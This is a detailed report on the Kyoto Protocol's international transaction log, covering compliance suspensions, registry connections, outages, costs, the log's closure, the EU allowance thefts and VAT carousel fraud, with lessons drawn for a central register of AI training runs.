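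In 2012, 38 states submitted tables for 2011. Three states' tables disagreed with the log at first. Those states corrected them, and UNFCCC found that the new versions matched.

This is good evidence that states accurately reported what had passed through the log, but weaker evidence that the transactions were proper. The tables and the log described the same events, so if someone had ordered a transfer without the right to do so, it would have appeared in both.

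The log's administrator invited people who ran national registries to assess other states, so each assessor was independent of the state under review. Using them spread knowledge between registries and kept the log's costs down. In 2012, 28 of them took part, and most of the problems they found were gaps in reporting. Some states had not supplied the account information that the rules required them to make public, and some had not properly explained what they had done about the previous year's recommendations.

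A working group of registry administrators also suggested in 2012 that governments require external security audits of registries, based on the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. Its members evidently did not think the annual assessment was enough to show that a registry was secure.

### Losing the right to trade

The Compliance Committee had a facilitative branch, which gave advice, and an enforcement branch, which could take away a state's eligibility to trade. Once reviewers had raised a question, the enforcement branch invited written arguments, held a hearing if the state asked for one, and adopted a preliminary finding. The state could respond before the branch made its decision final.

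Six states lost their eligibility between 2008 and 2012, and all six got it back:

| State | Ground | Declared ineligible | Reinstated | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | System for estimating emissions | 17 April 2008 | 13 November 2008 | 7 months |
| Croatia | Calculation of assigned amount and reserve | 26 November 2009 | 8 February 2012 | 26 months |
| Bulgaria | System for estimating emissions | 28 June 2010 | 4 February 2011 | 7 months |
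| Romania | System for estimating emissions | 27 August 2011 | 13 July 2012 | 10 months |
| Ukraine | System for estimating emissions | 12 October 2011 | 9 March 2012 | 5 months |
| Lithuania | System for estimating emissions | 21 December 2011 | 24 October 2012 | 10 months |

Greece's case was the first, and the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) reproduces the decisions in full. Every state with a target needed a "national system", meaning the institutions, procedures and trained staff to compile its emissions inventory. In the first half of 2007 Greece moved the technical work from a contractor to its environment ministry, and by early 2008 it had given part of that work to another contractor. The reviewers had no chance to meet the new staff, and Greece told them too little about how the old team had passed on its knowledge. The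 inventory due on 15 April 2007 arrived on 23 November.

Greece described its progress at the hearing and submitted its 2008 inventory on time. The branch replied that one punctual inventory did not prove that the system could keep working after a change of staff. It declared Greece in breach, with one member voting against. It required a plan within three months and made Greece ineligible to trade until the branch considered the matter resolved. In October it found the plan inadequate. Greece sent a better one on 27 October, and the branch restored the country's eligibility 17 days later, as UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2009) records.

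The cases of Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania also concerned national systems. According to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2011), Ukraine asked the branch to postpone its final decision because the officials it needed to send would be busy that week with reviewers visiting the country. The proposal did not get enough votes. Ukraine applied for reinstatement in January 2012. The branch deferred the request in February, because Ukraine had not finished carrying out its plan, and granted it in March.

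UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2012) shows that the branch turned down Lithuania's request in July 2012 and reinstated the country only after experts carried out an expedited review at the end of September.

Croatia disagreed with the reviewers over the size of its assigned amount and its reserve. The decision had the same consequences as for Greece, according to IISD (2011), a policy institute that reports on UN negotiations. Croatia appealed to the full meeting of the parties in January 2010 and declined to submit a plan in the meantime. Governments took up the appeal at their next session but did not finish considering it. Croatia withdrew it in August 2011 and said in December that it was prepared to accept the reviewers' figures. The secretariat confirmed within three days that the figures were in its database, and the branch restored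 Croatia's eligibility in February.

### From a committee decision to a refused transfer

Under the 2005 design, a suspension reached the log through the compilation and accounting database, as the official figures did. From then on, transfers into or out of the suspended state's registry failed the eligibility checks, whether or not the state's own administrator cooperated.

A suspended state could still issue its own units, and firms within the state could still trade with each other. But the state could not use credits from projects in developing countries to meet its target, because the log also checked eligibility when a state retired those credits.

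The committee recorded the time of each of the four reinstatements in 2012 to the second. Croatia, for example, became eligible again at 9:53:32 Greenwich Mean Time. This precision makes sense if software has to decide whether a transfer came before or after the ruling. The log's administrator helped the branch confirm the changes in four registries' eligibility that year.

The two earliest suspensions had less practical effect than their dates suggest. Greece's registry did not connect to the log until 16 October 2008, so it could not have sent Kyoto units through the log anyway for the first six months of its seven-month suspension. Croatia's registry went live on 11 December 2009, about two weeks after the final decision, and could not trade abroad for its first two years on the log.

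All six suspensions resulted from expert reviews of emissions data, which the log could not check. None resulted from a failed reconciliation or from a registry completing a refused transaction. The log blocked mismatched units, which was probably enough to make registries correct their records.

The branch did consider one case about a registry. Canada had not set up its registry when reviewers visited to examine its initial report, and it later blamed its procurement procedures, which had begun only in July 2007. The independent assessment of Canada's new registry came out on 12 June 2008, two days before the hearing, and found that it met the requirements well enough. The branch concluded that Canada had been in breach when the review report appeared in April but had since done enough to avoid a finding of non-compliance. The branch then dropped the case.

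A state that broke the rules did not always lose its eligibility, either. In August 2012 the branch confirmed that Slovakia's national system had fallen short of the guidelines, but left Slovakia free to trade because the system was only partly impaired. The UNFCCC also lists a second case against Ukraine and one each against Monaco, Kazakhstan and Liechtenstein.

The procedure was slow. Of the 38 reviews of reports submitted in 2010, 18 finished more than a year after the reports were due. Lithuania lost its eligibility in December 2011 over problems that reviewers had found in its 2010 report. The enforcement branch also had trouble getting enough members to attend. This delayed its preliminary finding on Ukraine, and at several later meetings it had to collect the missing votes electronically. The committee blamed the attendance problem partly on the UNFCCC's refusal to pay travel costs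 for all members.

Suspension gave the committee some leverage because states and their firms wanted to trade. A central register that only collected reports of training runs would have no market to exclude anyone from. This inference from the Kyoto cases suggests that governments would have to find another way to reward accurate reporting or penalize its absence.

### The power to disconnect

A suspended registry remained connected to the log. Whether the log's administrator could cut a registry off altogether was less clear.

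Decision 16/CP.10 asked the administrator to set up and maintain secure connections with registries on the basis of "their fulfilment of technical requirements". This gave the administrator grounds to keep out a registry that had not passed the tests, but the decision did not expressly allow it to disconnect one already in operation.

In day-to-day work the administrator had somewhat more power than this. When a registry's clock drifted, the log's service desk followed a procedure that could end in a change to the registry's operational status, the setting that determined which messages the log would accept. In 2010 the administrator introduced additional status settings and a procedure for security incidents, and in 2011 it revised the clock procedure to give registries more time to correct their clocks before their status changed. It could therefore restrict a registry for at least some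 technical reasons, but nothing in the 2004 decision authorized it to act against a state that was deliberately breaking the rules.

In 2012 the same working group that proposed security audits suggested that governments consider asking the administrator to disconnect "rogue or malfunctioning registries or registries that are under security attacks". Security attacks were a practical concern because thefts had led the European Union to suspend trading the year before. The group's members probably did not think the administrator already had a clear mandate to disconnect registries, or they would have had little need to propose it.

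The idea was still a recommendation when the UNFCCC published its report that November, and it is unclear whether governments ever acted on it. The report also passed on a request from the registry administrators' forum to charge registries for the cost of incidents they caused, and left that decision to governments as well.

If the log had disconnected a registry, it could not have reconciled its records with that registry's, so the administrator would have lost its nightly view of the registry's holdings when they most needed watching. Suspension may have been the better tool against a state that was breaking the rules, since it stopped transfers abroad and left reconciliation running. The case for disconnection was stronger when a registry was under attack.

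### Canada's withdrawal

None of these measures could keep a state in the treaty, and Canada withdrew. Its target for 2008 to 2012 was 6% below base-year emissions, but its emissions were projected to be 21% above them. If base-year emissions are 100, Canada's allowance for the five years was 5 × 94 = 470 and its expected emissions were 5 × 121 = 605. To comply, it would have had to acquire units for the difference of 135, which is more than it emitted in the base year. Canada had told reviewers that it did not plan to make significant use of the Kyoto trading mechanisms.

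In February 2012, the facilitative branch took this up as an early warning of possible non-compliance. Canada had already given notice of withdrawal, effective 15 December 2012. The branch wrote to offer a dialogue and advice. Canada's climate ambassador replied in April that the country would no longer be a party when compliance was assessed, so there was "little value" in going further. In October, the branch published the letters and closed the matter.

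Canada's withdrawal took effect 16 days before the end of the commitment period, and the final accounts were not due until 2015. Canada's registry had been connected to the log for less than three years. The log's administrator planned to disconnect the registry before the end of 2012 and expected to lose Canada's annual fee of €125,527.

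## Launch, outages, cost and closure

Nearly all states connected to the log late, and Canada was among the last. Governments had asked for a log that registries could link to by April 2007. The secretariat met that deadline, and UNFCCC's *Progress on the implementation of the international transaction log* records the governments' thanks. But no registry sent a live transaction through the log until 14 November 2007, seven weeks before the commitment period began, and most European registries took another eleven months.

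### Getting the registries connected

A registry had to pass three stages before it could connect, which UNFCCC set out in its 2007 report on the log:

1. The registry's administrator answered a questionnaire about how the registry operated and sent supporting documents. The contractor that ran the log compared these with fixed criteria.
2. The registry showed that it could reach the log and met the standards for security and authentication.
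3. The registry ran a set of test transactions, reconciliations and notices.

By 20 November 2007, 35 registries had passed both technical stages, but only 26 had passed the document review. The secretariat ran six copies of the log, one for live transactions and five for testing and troubleshooting. It had planned four, and added two because registry administrators asked for them.

Japan's registry and the CDM registry went live together on 14 November. The CDM executive board, which oversees projects in developing countries, had been issuing credits provisionally since October 2005, as the secretariat had suggested in 2003. About 92 million of these credits still needed the log's approval. The log checked all of the roughly 400 transactions that had created them and found no faults. Japan then received the first credits.

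The European registries were almost ready too. Of these, 25 of the 26 had passed the technical tests, and they had planned to switch to the international log in mid-November along with the European Union's supplementary log. But the supplementary log had technical problems. It didn't connect to a test copy of the international log until that month, so nobody had tested the two together.

The European switch was also a bigger job than the first connections, because the Union's trading scheme had been running since 2005 and firms already held allowances. The registries and the European log had to restore those holdings during the changeover. According to the UNFCCC, the registries held three rehearsals in 2008. In May, five of them practised restoring account holdings and found several technical and organisational problems. In July and August, all the registries then in the scheme went through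 the whole switch on test systems. In September, they checked their live connections.

The real switch began on 6 October 2008, and 25 registries were live ten days later. Norway and Liechtenstein followed on 21 October, two days ahead of schedule. The log processed 168 transactions in September and 9,179 in October.

| Date of live connection | Registries | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2007 | Japan, CDM registry | 2 |
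| 3–4 December 2007 | New Zealand, Switzerland | 4 |
| March and July 2008 | Russia, Hungary | 6 |
| 16 October 2008 | 24 European Union member states, European Community | 31 |
| 21–28 October 2008 | Liechtenstein, Norway, Ukraine | 34 |
| 19 December 2008 | Australia | 35 |
| December 2009 to May 2010 | Croatia, Canada, Iceland | 38 |

The total was still 38 in October 2012. It included the CDM registry but not Monaco, which had passed its assessment in April 2008 but did not connect until July 2015.

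### Time lost to outages

When the log was down, registries could not complete any transaction that needed its approval. More trade depended on the log than the Kyoto rules required. Registries recorded about 400,000 transactions in the year to October 2010, and 58% of these were transfers between accounts in the same registry, according to UNFCCC's breakdown. European registries had to send even these transfers through the log to reach the European log, so a sale between two French firms could not go through while the United Nations system, in a British data centre, was down. Japan, Switzerland and New Zealand, which were outside the European scheme, recorded no transfers of this kind.

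The published availability figures look better than the registries' actual experience:

| Period | Published availability | Planned outages | Unplanned outages | Availability counting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 to September 2009 | 99.63% | 63 hours | 32 hours | 98.9% |
| September 2009 to August 2010 | 99.64% | 243 hours | 30 hours | 96.9% |
| November 2011 to August 2012 | 99.89% | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
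| October 2024 to September 2025 | 100% | About 59 hours | None | 99.33% |

In the first of these years, unplanned outages took up 32 of 8,760 hours, or 0.37% of the time. That is the whole gap between 99.63% and 100%, so the percentage must leave out planned outages. It overstated the log's actual availability most in the second year, when planned work closed the log for slightly more than ten days. If UNFCCC used the same method in 2012, 99.89% would mean about eight hours of unplanned outages over ten months, plus an unknown amount of planned downtime. Administrators knew about planned outages in advance and could warn their account holders, but nobody could settle a sale during one.

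At first, registries had no agreed terms for using the log. A working group drafted some, but its members disagreed about the document's legal status, the level of service the log should provide and the secretariat's liability. In 2008 the secretariat postponed the work until it knew what such commitments would cost. The log's service desk was open at all hours in 2008, but by late 2009 it was closing from midnight on Friday until 8 p.m. on Sunday.

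The log needed high availability because registries had to wait for its response. This suggests that a central log for training runs could tolerate long outages if it only received reports, since a company could file a day late with little harm. If companies needed the log's approval before starting a run, an outage would leave expensive computers idle.

### Lost messages, refusals and mismatches

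A transfer could also fail while the log was running normally. The annual reports distinguish terminated transactions, which failed a check, from cancelled ones, which had not finished within 24 hours. Cancellations usually indicated a communication problem. In February 2009, for example, a configuration fault caused one national registry to lose 761 messages in one incident.

In a similar incident in February 2012, one registry proposed more than 80 internal transfers within two minutes. The international log never received confirmation from the European log that it had processed them, and cancelled the whole batch. Several other large European batches got stuck that month, which raised the average completion time. Such delays were unusual. Even in the international log's first year, 43% of transactions finished within ten seconds and 99% within ten minutes.

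The reasons for terminated transactions show what the log's checks were catching. In 2010 UNFCCC attributed 60% of terminations to limitations in how the technical standards ordered messages, and 18% to registries that proposed transactions before the log listed them as fully operational. Another 10% involved units flagged during reconciliation, and 8% resulted from faulty registry software. The remaining 4% had other causes, including refusals by the buyer's registry.

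None of the named categories covers a state trying to sell more units than it was allowed to, or to trade while ineligible. A few such attempts may be in the remaining 4%, but nearly all the rejections were technical failures. The policy checks can still deter violations, because a government has little reason to propose a sale it knows the log will reject.

Some failures came from storing units in blocks of serial numbers. Whenever a holder sold part of a block, the registry had to split it. After enough sales, some transaction proposals and reconciliations listed so many small blocks that the systems could not process them. The registry administrators rejected a plan to merge the blocks and instead limited the number of blocks per transaction.

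The log also approved mistaken transactions that broke no rule. Several firms accidentally cancelled units and asked for them back, although cancellation was supposed to be irreversible. In 2009 the administrators agreed on a procedure for reversing such cancellations, and in 2010 they agreed on a similar one for mistaken retirements.

UNFCCC's 2009 report traced 90% of terminated transactions and 82% of failed reconciliations to six unnamed registries. Trade was almost as concentrated, with the six busiest registries, led by France and Denmark, accounting for 83% of recorded transactions that year. If these were the same six, their termination rate was only a little above average. Trading volume explains the failed reconciliations less well, since every registry had to reconcile its records, however little it traded. The service desk spent a large share of its budget resolving both kinds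 of failure by hand.

Twenty-nine registries failed reconciliation on one night in August 2012 and again on one night in October. The secretariat attributed both failures to similar incidents, which it did not describe. The European Union had moved 29 registries onto a shared system that June, so the fault probably lay in that system or its connection to the log. When several registries had mismatches in February, before the move, the secretariat found no common cause. A shared system means less software to maintain, but one fault can affect every registry on it.

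### Who paid for the log

The log's budget fell from €6.15 million for 2010 and 2011 to €5.77 million for 2012 and 2013, which included a reserve of about €240,000. For 2010 and 2011, the secretariat planned a staff of seven and expected contractors and outside consultants to account for 58% of spending. Keeping the live and backup systems running took nearly half of the contractors' share.

These figures cover only the central system. Each of the 37 states also paid for its own registry.

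States with registries paid for the log through annual fees, and each state's share was fixed regardless of how much it used the log. Japan paid €428,028 in 2010 and recorded 934 transactions in the year to October, while Denmark paid €37,882 and recorded 55,123. Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, France and Italy together paid 59% of the total. Estonia paid €815.

Many payments arrived late. A lack of money had already delayed the log's development, and the secretariat introduced the fees in 2007 because it was about $2.5 million short. By 20 November 2007, states had paid only $885,071. The secretariat put off hiring staff, gave registries less help with testing and took advances from other funds. Later collections were better but still slow. About 40% of the 2009 fees were unpaid in April 2009, 35% of the 2010 fees in April 2010, and 17% of the 2012 fees in mid-August 2012.

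The secretariat set fees in dollars but paid most of its bills in euros, so a fall in the dollar could leave it short even if every state paid on time. From 2010 it budgeted in euros and kept a reserve of about one month's spending, though it had asked for three.

Governments also allowed the secretariat to suspend a state's registry from the log for not paying its fee, after two reminders, a final reminder and a consultation. In 2009 it suspended Russia's registry over an unpaid 2008 fee of $121,455, and it reconnected the registry on 21 October 2010, after Russia had paid. The secretariat therefore had a clearer mandate to disconnect a registry for non-payment than for deliberately breaking the rules.

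Nearly all the money came in eventually. UNFCCC's *Report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2025) shows a shortfall of €374,812 carried over from 2007 and almost nothing since. (This leaves out Canada's fee for 2013, which the secretariat did not carry forward.)

The two-year budget fell to €3.32 million for 2024 and 2025. States paid no fees for those years because unspent money from earlier periods covered all of it. The log had moved to cloud servers in 2019, and its transactions took an average of 1.1 seconds.

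By 2025, the international transaction log had very little left to do. Its annual budget per recorded transaction was about €8 in 2010 and €325 in 2025. Most of the cost came from keeping a secure system available, and only a small part depended on the number of transactions. A log of large training runs would probably also have few entries, so its cost would depend mainly on how secure it had to be and how quickly it had to respond.

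### Closing the log

A second Kyoto commitment period ran from 2013 to 2020, and states had until 9 September 2023 to settle their accounts for it. After that date they could no longer transfer units to one another. In the year to September 2025 the log recorded 5,105 transactions, of which 5,031 were cancellations. One state, Liechtenstein, still had to retire units and had an open compliance case. The log's administrator helped it retire them on 9 September 2025.

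In October 2025 the secretariat warned that the log would stop by the end of the year unless governments agreed on a new budget. At the end of August the log's fund held about $5.5 million in unspent money, enough for more than two further years at the existing budget, but governments had to authorise the spending.

Governments took up the question at the climate conference in Belém, Brazil, that November. A UNFCCC draft dated 12 November included two possible closing dates, the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, and the option of adopting no text. By the draft of two days later, negotiators had settled on 31 March 2026. That draft noted that states had met their targets, that the number of transactions was falling and that national registries were expensive to maintain. Governments then adopted a decision on the closure.

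States could disconnect their registries early and close them, or wait for the secretariat to disconnect them on the closing date. A state that wanted its registry to keep working afterwards might have to change the software, as UNFCCC explained in a notice on 12 December 2025:

| Action in a national registry | Shortly before closure | After closure, with unmodified software |
|---|---|---|
| Issue or retire units | No | No |
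| Transfer units to another national registry | No | No |
| Receive project credits from the CDM registry | Yes | No |
| Cancel units | Yes | No |
| Move units between two accounts of the same type | Yes | Only if the software could do this without the log's approval |

The loss of cancellation mattered most. Holders could already no longer sell their units abroad or use them towards a target, so cancelling them was almost the only option left. Registries needed the log's approval for each cancellation, so once the log closed, a firm without new software might be unable to cancel its units. The secretariat planned to adapt the CDM registry so that it could issue and cancel credits without the log until 31 December 2026.

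The December notice describes the closure as scheduled, so it does not establish whether the log stopped on the day.

National registries depended on the log because they had to wait for its approval even for domestic transactions. If national registries of training runs only sent copies of their records to a central log, they could presumably keep working after the log closed.

The draft of 14 November also set 30 September 2026 as the end of the administrator's role. It recognised the historical importance of the log's records and asked the secretariat to archive them for the long term if funds were available.

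## Theft and tax fraud

Between January 2010 and January 2011, thieves took about 3.9 million EU allowances, worth some €57 million, from accounts in European registries, based on losses reported at the time. As far as is known, they attacked the registries and their users but not the log. Without needing to break into any system, other criminals used allowances to steal an estimated €5 billion in value added tax (VAT), nearly ninety times as much.

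### Phishing in early 2010

On 28 January 2010, account holders in several European registries received fake emails asking them to enter their account details on a website. In Germany, seven of nearly 2,000 registry users did so, and the thieves used their passwords to transfer about 250,000 allowances, worth €3 million at about €12 each. The German Federal Environment Agency, which ran the registry, warned its users the same day, stopped outgoing transactions on 29 January and planned to reopen on 4 February (*Phishing attack on emissions trading accounts*, 2010). By then the units had gone. The thieves moved them to an account in Denmark and sold them, according to D+C, a German development magazine.

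Some of the units probably took another route. On the same day, Armstrong, a flooring manufacturer with two factories in Germany, lost 21,000 allowances to an email fraud. The allowances went directly from its German account to the British account of Winnington Networks, a trading company that had no part in the fraud and immediately sold them on.

The English High Court's judgment in *Armstrong DLW GmbH v Winnington Networks Ltd* (2012) describes a difference between the German and UK registries. Both gave each authorised user a username and password. The UK registry also required a digital certificate on the user's own computer, so a thief with only the password could not get in from another machine. The German registry did not require a certificate at the time. It had a procedure for a second person to approve each transaction, but presumably not every account used it.

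The log's administrator cut off the affected registries by suspending their encrypted connections, and drew up an emergency procedure, which it used when a second wave of phishing followed in March. That spring the UNFCCC secretariat also supervised the log's first annual penetration test and security audit, which found the log secure and led to only a few recommendations for improvement. The test and audit did little for account holders, because the thieves had not needed to break into the log.

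### The theft from Holcim

In the largest reported theft from a single company, hackers got into the Romanian registry accounts of the cement company Holcim on 16 November 2010 and transferred 1.6 million allowances abroad. In *Holcim (Romania) v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) records that one million went to Italy and 600,000 to Liechtenstein. The trade magazine Global Cement gives the two destinations the other way round. It also reports that the units then passed through accounts in the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France to emissions exchanges in Paris and Amsterdam.

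The news report *Holcim mulls next move after EU court rejects carbon theft lawsuit* gives the market price that day as €14.60 per unit, so the stolen units were worth about €23.4 million. When Holcim sued the European Commission in July 2012, it valued the units it had not recovered at about €15 million. At the same price, that is roughly one million units, which suggests that Holcim had recovered nearly 600,000.

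### The thefts of January 2011

Three more thefts followed within nine days in January 2011. On 10 January, hackers reportedly took 488,000 units from an Austrian government account, and Austria closed its registry. The law firm HFW's *Are you a victim of stolen carbon credits*, published that April, gives the Austrian figure and dates the Greek and Czech thefts to 18 January. In Greece, the cement company Halyps lost 300,000 units. EU officials blamed the January attacks on hacking and phishing.

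At the price of €14.48 quoted that week, Austria's loss was worth about €7.1 million and Halyps's about €4.3 million. Within days Austria had traced almost half a million units and thought it could recover them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Security Breach Closes European Emissions Trading Systems*. It is unclear what happened to the Greek units.

The Czech theft coincided with a bomb threat. At around 12:30 p.m. on 18 January, police in Prague received a tip-off, and the staff of OTE, the operator of the Czech registry, had to leave their offices. The next morning a trading firm, Blackstone Global Ventures, found its account nearly empty. Its carbon portfolio manager, Nikos Tornikidis, told CNET that someone had also changed the account's contact details, which he thought required administrator rights at the registry (*Hackers Hit Market for Carbon Trading*, republished by CBS News). Some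 people suspected an insider, though a trader close to the matter believed it was hacking.

The firm Blackstone lost 475,000 units, worth nearly €7 million. The Czech registry counted about 1.3 million units missing from six accounts, worth about €18.8 million. Some early reports, including EurActiv's *Great carbon theft may have netted €28m of permits*, gave Blackstone's loss as the total for the whole registry.

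The Czech units went to accounts in Poland, Italy, Estonia, Liechtenstein and Germany, and possibly elsewhere. The registry gave Blackstone the serial numbers of its missing units, and Blackstone hoped that the first buyers still held them.

Estimates of the combined loss grew over the following weeks:

| Date of estimate | Units stolen | What the estimate seems to cover |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2011 | 500,000 | Little more than Blackstone's loss |
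| 21 January 2011 | About 2 million | The January thefts, with some registries yet to confirm their losses |
| 12 April 2011 | 3.1 million | The January thefts plus one million units taken from Holcim |

The first estimate came from a Commission spokeswoman, as Agence Europe's *CO2 market suspended following online attacks* (2011) reported, and the second from the Commission's answers to questions in Mondo Visione's *Emissions Trading* (2011). HFW published the third, and lists the thefts that make it up. It dates Holcim's loss to 18 January 2011, two months after the date in the court record, and puts it at one million units instead of 1.6 million. The HFW figure may reflect only the units that Holcim was still missing. Without Holcim, HFW's list comes to:

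488,000 + 300,000 + 1,300,000 = 2,088,000

This is close to the Commission's estimate of two million, so Holcim probably accounts for most of the difference between the two totals. Neither total is likely to be exact, since Estonia and Poland also reported attacks that January.

### Why the central checks let stolen units through

The transfer of one million units from Holcim's account to Italy broke none of the rules the log enforced. The proposal came from the real Romanian registry, which held the units. Holcim had not ordered the transfer, but the log could not check who had ordered it.

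Reconciliation could not reveal the theft afterwards, because both registries and the log had recorded the same transfer. For the same reason, the log would not block the next sale. A thief who moved the units through four countries produced four valid transactions.

Fast settlement also helped the thieves. Tornikidis said a seller of allowances could get money out of the system "in a matter of hours", which was not possible in other markets. The log was built to finish transfers quickly, and most victims would not notice a loss until they next looked at their accounts.

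Because the stolen units were EU allowances, descriptions of the thefts often mention only the European log. The High Court, for example, says that all trades in allowances went through it. But the international log was involved too:

| Transfer of EU allowances | International log | European log |
|---|---|---|
| Between two countries, before the registries connected to the international log in 2008 | Not involved | Checked it |
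| Between two countries, in 2010 and 2011 | Checked it against the Kyoto rules | Checked it against the Union's rules |
| Between two accounts in one registry, in 2010 and 2011 | Passed it on | Checked it |

The last row follows from the way European registries were connected. A 2011 UNFCCC report lists 63,603 transfers between accounts in the same registry. All but 50 of them, which were in Russia, took place in registries belonging to the European scheme. Any stolen unit that crossed a border in 2010 or 2011 therefore passed the checks of both logs. In early 2010 the Commission proposed separating EU allowances from Kyoto units so that transfers of allowances could skip the international log, but the thefts took place before that change was made.

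By the same reasoning, a central log for training runs would accept a report filed or altered through a company's stolen login, as long as the figures were consistent. Thieves would have less to gain financially, since nobody could sell the report.

### The suspension of 19 January 2011

The European Commission stopped most trading at 7 p.m. Central European Time on 19 January 2011, the day Blackstone discovered its loss. The Commission's *Announcement of transitional measure* (2011) applied the suspension to every registry in the European scheme, including those nobody had attacked, for at least a week. Governments could still allocate allowances and companies could still surrender them to cover their emissions, but nobody could transfer units to another account.

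The log's administrator had already disconnected registries that were attacked in December and January, and required a report on each security incident before reconnecting them. It evidently acted before governments had settled how far its power to disconnect registries extended. Disconnecting a registry stopped more units from leaving it, but units that had already left could still be transferred elsewhere. The Commission's suspension froze those units wherever they were in the European scheme.

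On the same day, the clearing house LCH.Clearnet told members in *LCH EnClear EUA and CER Spot Emissions Contracts* (2011) that it would register no further trades for immediate delivery. Such trades made up less than a fifth of the market in 2010. Most of the rest was in futures, which firms could keep trading because delivery came later. An analyst at Barclays Capital predicted that the closure would cost carbon traders about €70 million a week, though the Commission saw no effect on prices. In the log's statistics, the share of terminated transactions rose in January and February, presumably because some registries kept proposing transfers that could not go through.

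On 24 January the Commission and member states agreed on minimum security requirements. Each government had to send the Commission an independent report confirming that its registry met them, and the Commission promised 24 hours' notice before each reopening. The Commission kept the requirements confidential but compared them to those for online banking in its *Statement on the suspension of the EU ETS national registries* (2011). Traders therefore had to rely on the Commission's assurance that a reopened registry was safe.

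The registries of France, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and the United Kingdom were the first to pass the review and reopened on 4 February, according to the European Commission's *Update on transitional measure* (2011). Spain's became the seventh on 16 February, according to a later *Update on transitional measure*. The UNFCCC dates the last reopening to March. The German registry, which thieves had robbed a year earlier, escaped the January attacks and passed the review "without reservations", according to the Federal Environment Agency's *The German Emissions Trading Registry* (2011).

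Many other member states had done less since the first attacks. Member states had approved security guidelines in February 2010, but eleven months later a Commission spokeswoman said that registries in 14 of the 27 were not up to standard. Some governments had told the Commission that they could not afford the improvements. A Commission official replied that spending tens of thousands of euros on security could prevent millions in losses, and Jos Delbeke, the head of the Commission's climate department, publicly complained of negligence.

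A government that put off a security upgrade saved money, while the risk of theft fell on firms with accounts in its registry and on buyers in better-protected countries, who could end up holding stolen units. Kyoto's technical standards did not correct this, because they covered the connection between a registry and the log and let each state decide how its own users logged in. In 2010, the UNFCCC working group on security recommended ways to identify users, but the next year assessors found that some states had not accurately reported the changes they had made.

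The International Emissions Trading Association had also warned the Commission in early 2010, after the first frauds, and asked for controls against phishing and a centralised registry system, among other measures. Chemical Processing's *EU Carbon Trading Gets Hacked* (2011) reports that the association surveyed its members on what registries should have to do before they reopened. Most of the 20 or so that replied wanted a second form of identification besides a password, such as a code sent by text message. Far fewer wanted every transaction to need a second person's approval, although that would have made a single hijacked login much less useful.

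### Who owned a stolen unit

A company that knew the serial numbers of its stolen units could warn exchanges or publish the numbers on its website. But there was no public register of stolen units, and the Commission would not publish the numbers, saying that it had no authority to and that the registries had not given it complete information. Stolen units also remained valid, so a power company that bought one could generally use it to cover its emissions. Whether the victim could claim it back depended on national law. Lawyers at the 2003 Geneva workshop described by IETA/CCAR had pointed out that the treaty rules did not settle who owned a unit.

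On 24 November 2010, eight days after the theft, Holcim asked the Commission to have the national registries freeze the stolen units before anyone could use them. The Commission replied on 14 December that it had no power to block particular units and that transaction data were confidential for five years. It also rejected a request to halt all transfers until registries had the same security as banks, calling this disproportionate and without legal basis. On 19 January 2011, the Commission halted nearly all transfers in every registry.

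Holcim thought this inconsistent and sued for compensation. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in 2014, and the CJEU rejected Holcim's appeal on 7 April 2016. The regulation on registries allowed the Commission to suspend access to a whole registry if a security breach threatened the system. It also required registry administrators to block transfers out of a factory's account if the factory's emissions figures were late. But no provision let the Commission block individual units because they were stolen.

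Holcim also relied on the European log's automated check. If that check found an irregularity, the Commission had to inform the member states concerned, which then could not register further transactions with the units until they had resolved the problem. The CJEU held that this gave the Commission no power to block the units. The rule also depended on the check, which had let the theft through, and the General Court had already pointed out that Holcim had not shown that the check could have detected it.

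The Commission also acted lawfully in refusing to say where the units were. The regulation treated registry data as confidential, with exceptions for public bodies such as police, tax authorities and the EU's anti-fraud office. On 7 April 2011, the anti-fraud office sent Romanian prosecutors a CD-ROM and a hard drive with 300 gigabytes of data, and on the same day the Commission again refused to give Holcim any. The court reasoned that the prosecutors could pass the information on to Holcim, which could then sue whoever held the units. This took time, and meanwhile other firms, including International Power and ScottishPower, surrendered some of Holcim's units to cover their emissions. They said they had bought the units in good faith.

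One of Holcim's arguments relied on the Kyoto rules, which required registries to publish non-confidential information on their holdings and transactions. The CJEU answered that those rules applied to Kyoto units, which states used to meet treaty obligations, whereas EU allowances were commercial assets that companies could own. Between 2008 and 2012 the same electronic record could be both a Kyoto unit and an EU allowance, but its Kyoto status did not help a company trying to find it.

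Armstrong did better against Winnington in London. It could no longer recover the 21,000 units, so it claimed their value, about €250,000 at the price quoted in Germany. The judge decided that an allowance was intangible property under English law. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, this was partly because the holder of an allowance was legally entitled to avoid a fine.

For one of its claims, Armstrong had to show that the units were already held on trust when they reached Winnington. Clifford Chance's *Armstrong v Winnington taking allowances with the law* (2012) explains that the judge held that the thief became trustee of the units for Armstrong at the moment of the theft. The judge also found that Winnington knew enough to make it wrong to keep them. LCCSA's *Armstrong DLW GmbH v Winnington Networks Ltd* (2012) summarises his finding that Winnington had realised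 the seller might have no right to sell and had deliberately avoided asking the questions that an honest and reasonable buyer would have asked. Winnington was therefore liable. A buyer that had made proper enquiries would probably have had a stronger defence, and courts in other countries could reach a different result on the same facts.

### How the VAT fraud worked

Businesses in the European Union charge customers VAT and pay it to the tax authority. Business customers can usually claim back the VAT they have paid. When a business sells to a business in another member state, it charges no VAT. Criminals exploited this by importing goods without VAT, selling them at home with VAT, and disappearing with the tax.

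Suppose 100,000 allowances cost €12.50 each, or €1.25 million in total, and the VAT rate is 20%:

| Sale | Price before tax | VAT charged | Effect on the tax authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign firm sells to company A | €1.25 million | None | None |
| Company A sells to company B in the same country | €1.25 million | €250,000 | A keeps the tax and disappears |
| Company B sells to a foreign firm | €1.25 million | None | It refunds B the €250,000 |

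The tax authority has refunded €250,000 that it never received. The units are abroad again, and the group can bring them back through a new company A, which is why this is called carousel fraud. Ten rounds with the same 100,000 units would cost the government €2.5 million. Allowances suited the scheme because they were valuable, needed no lorries or warehouses, and could change hands in minutes.

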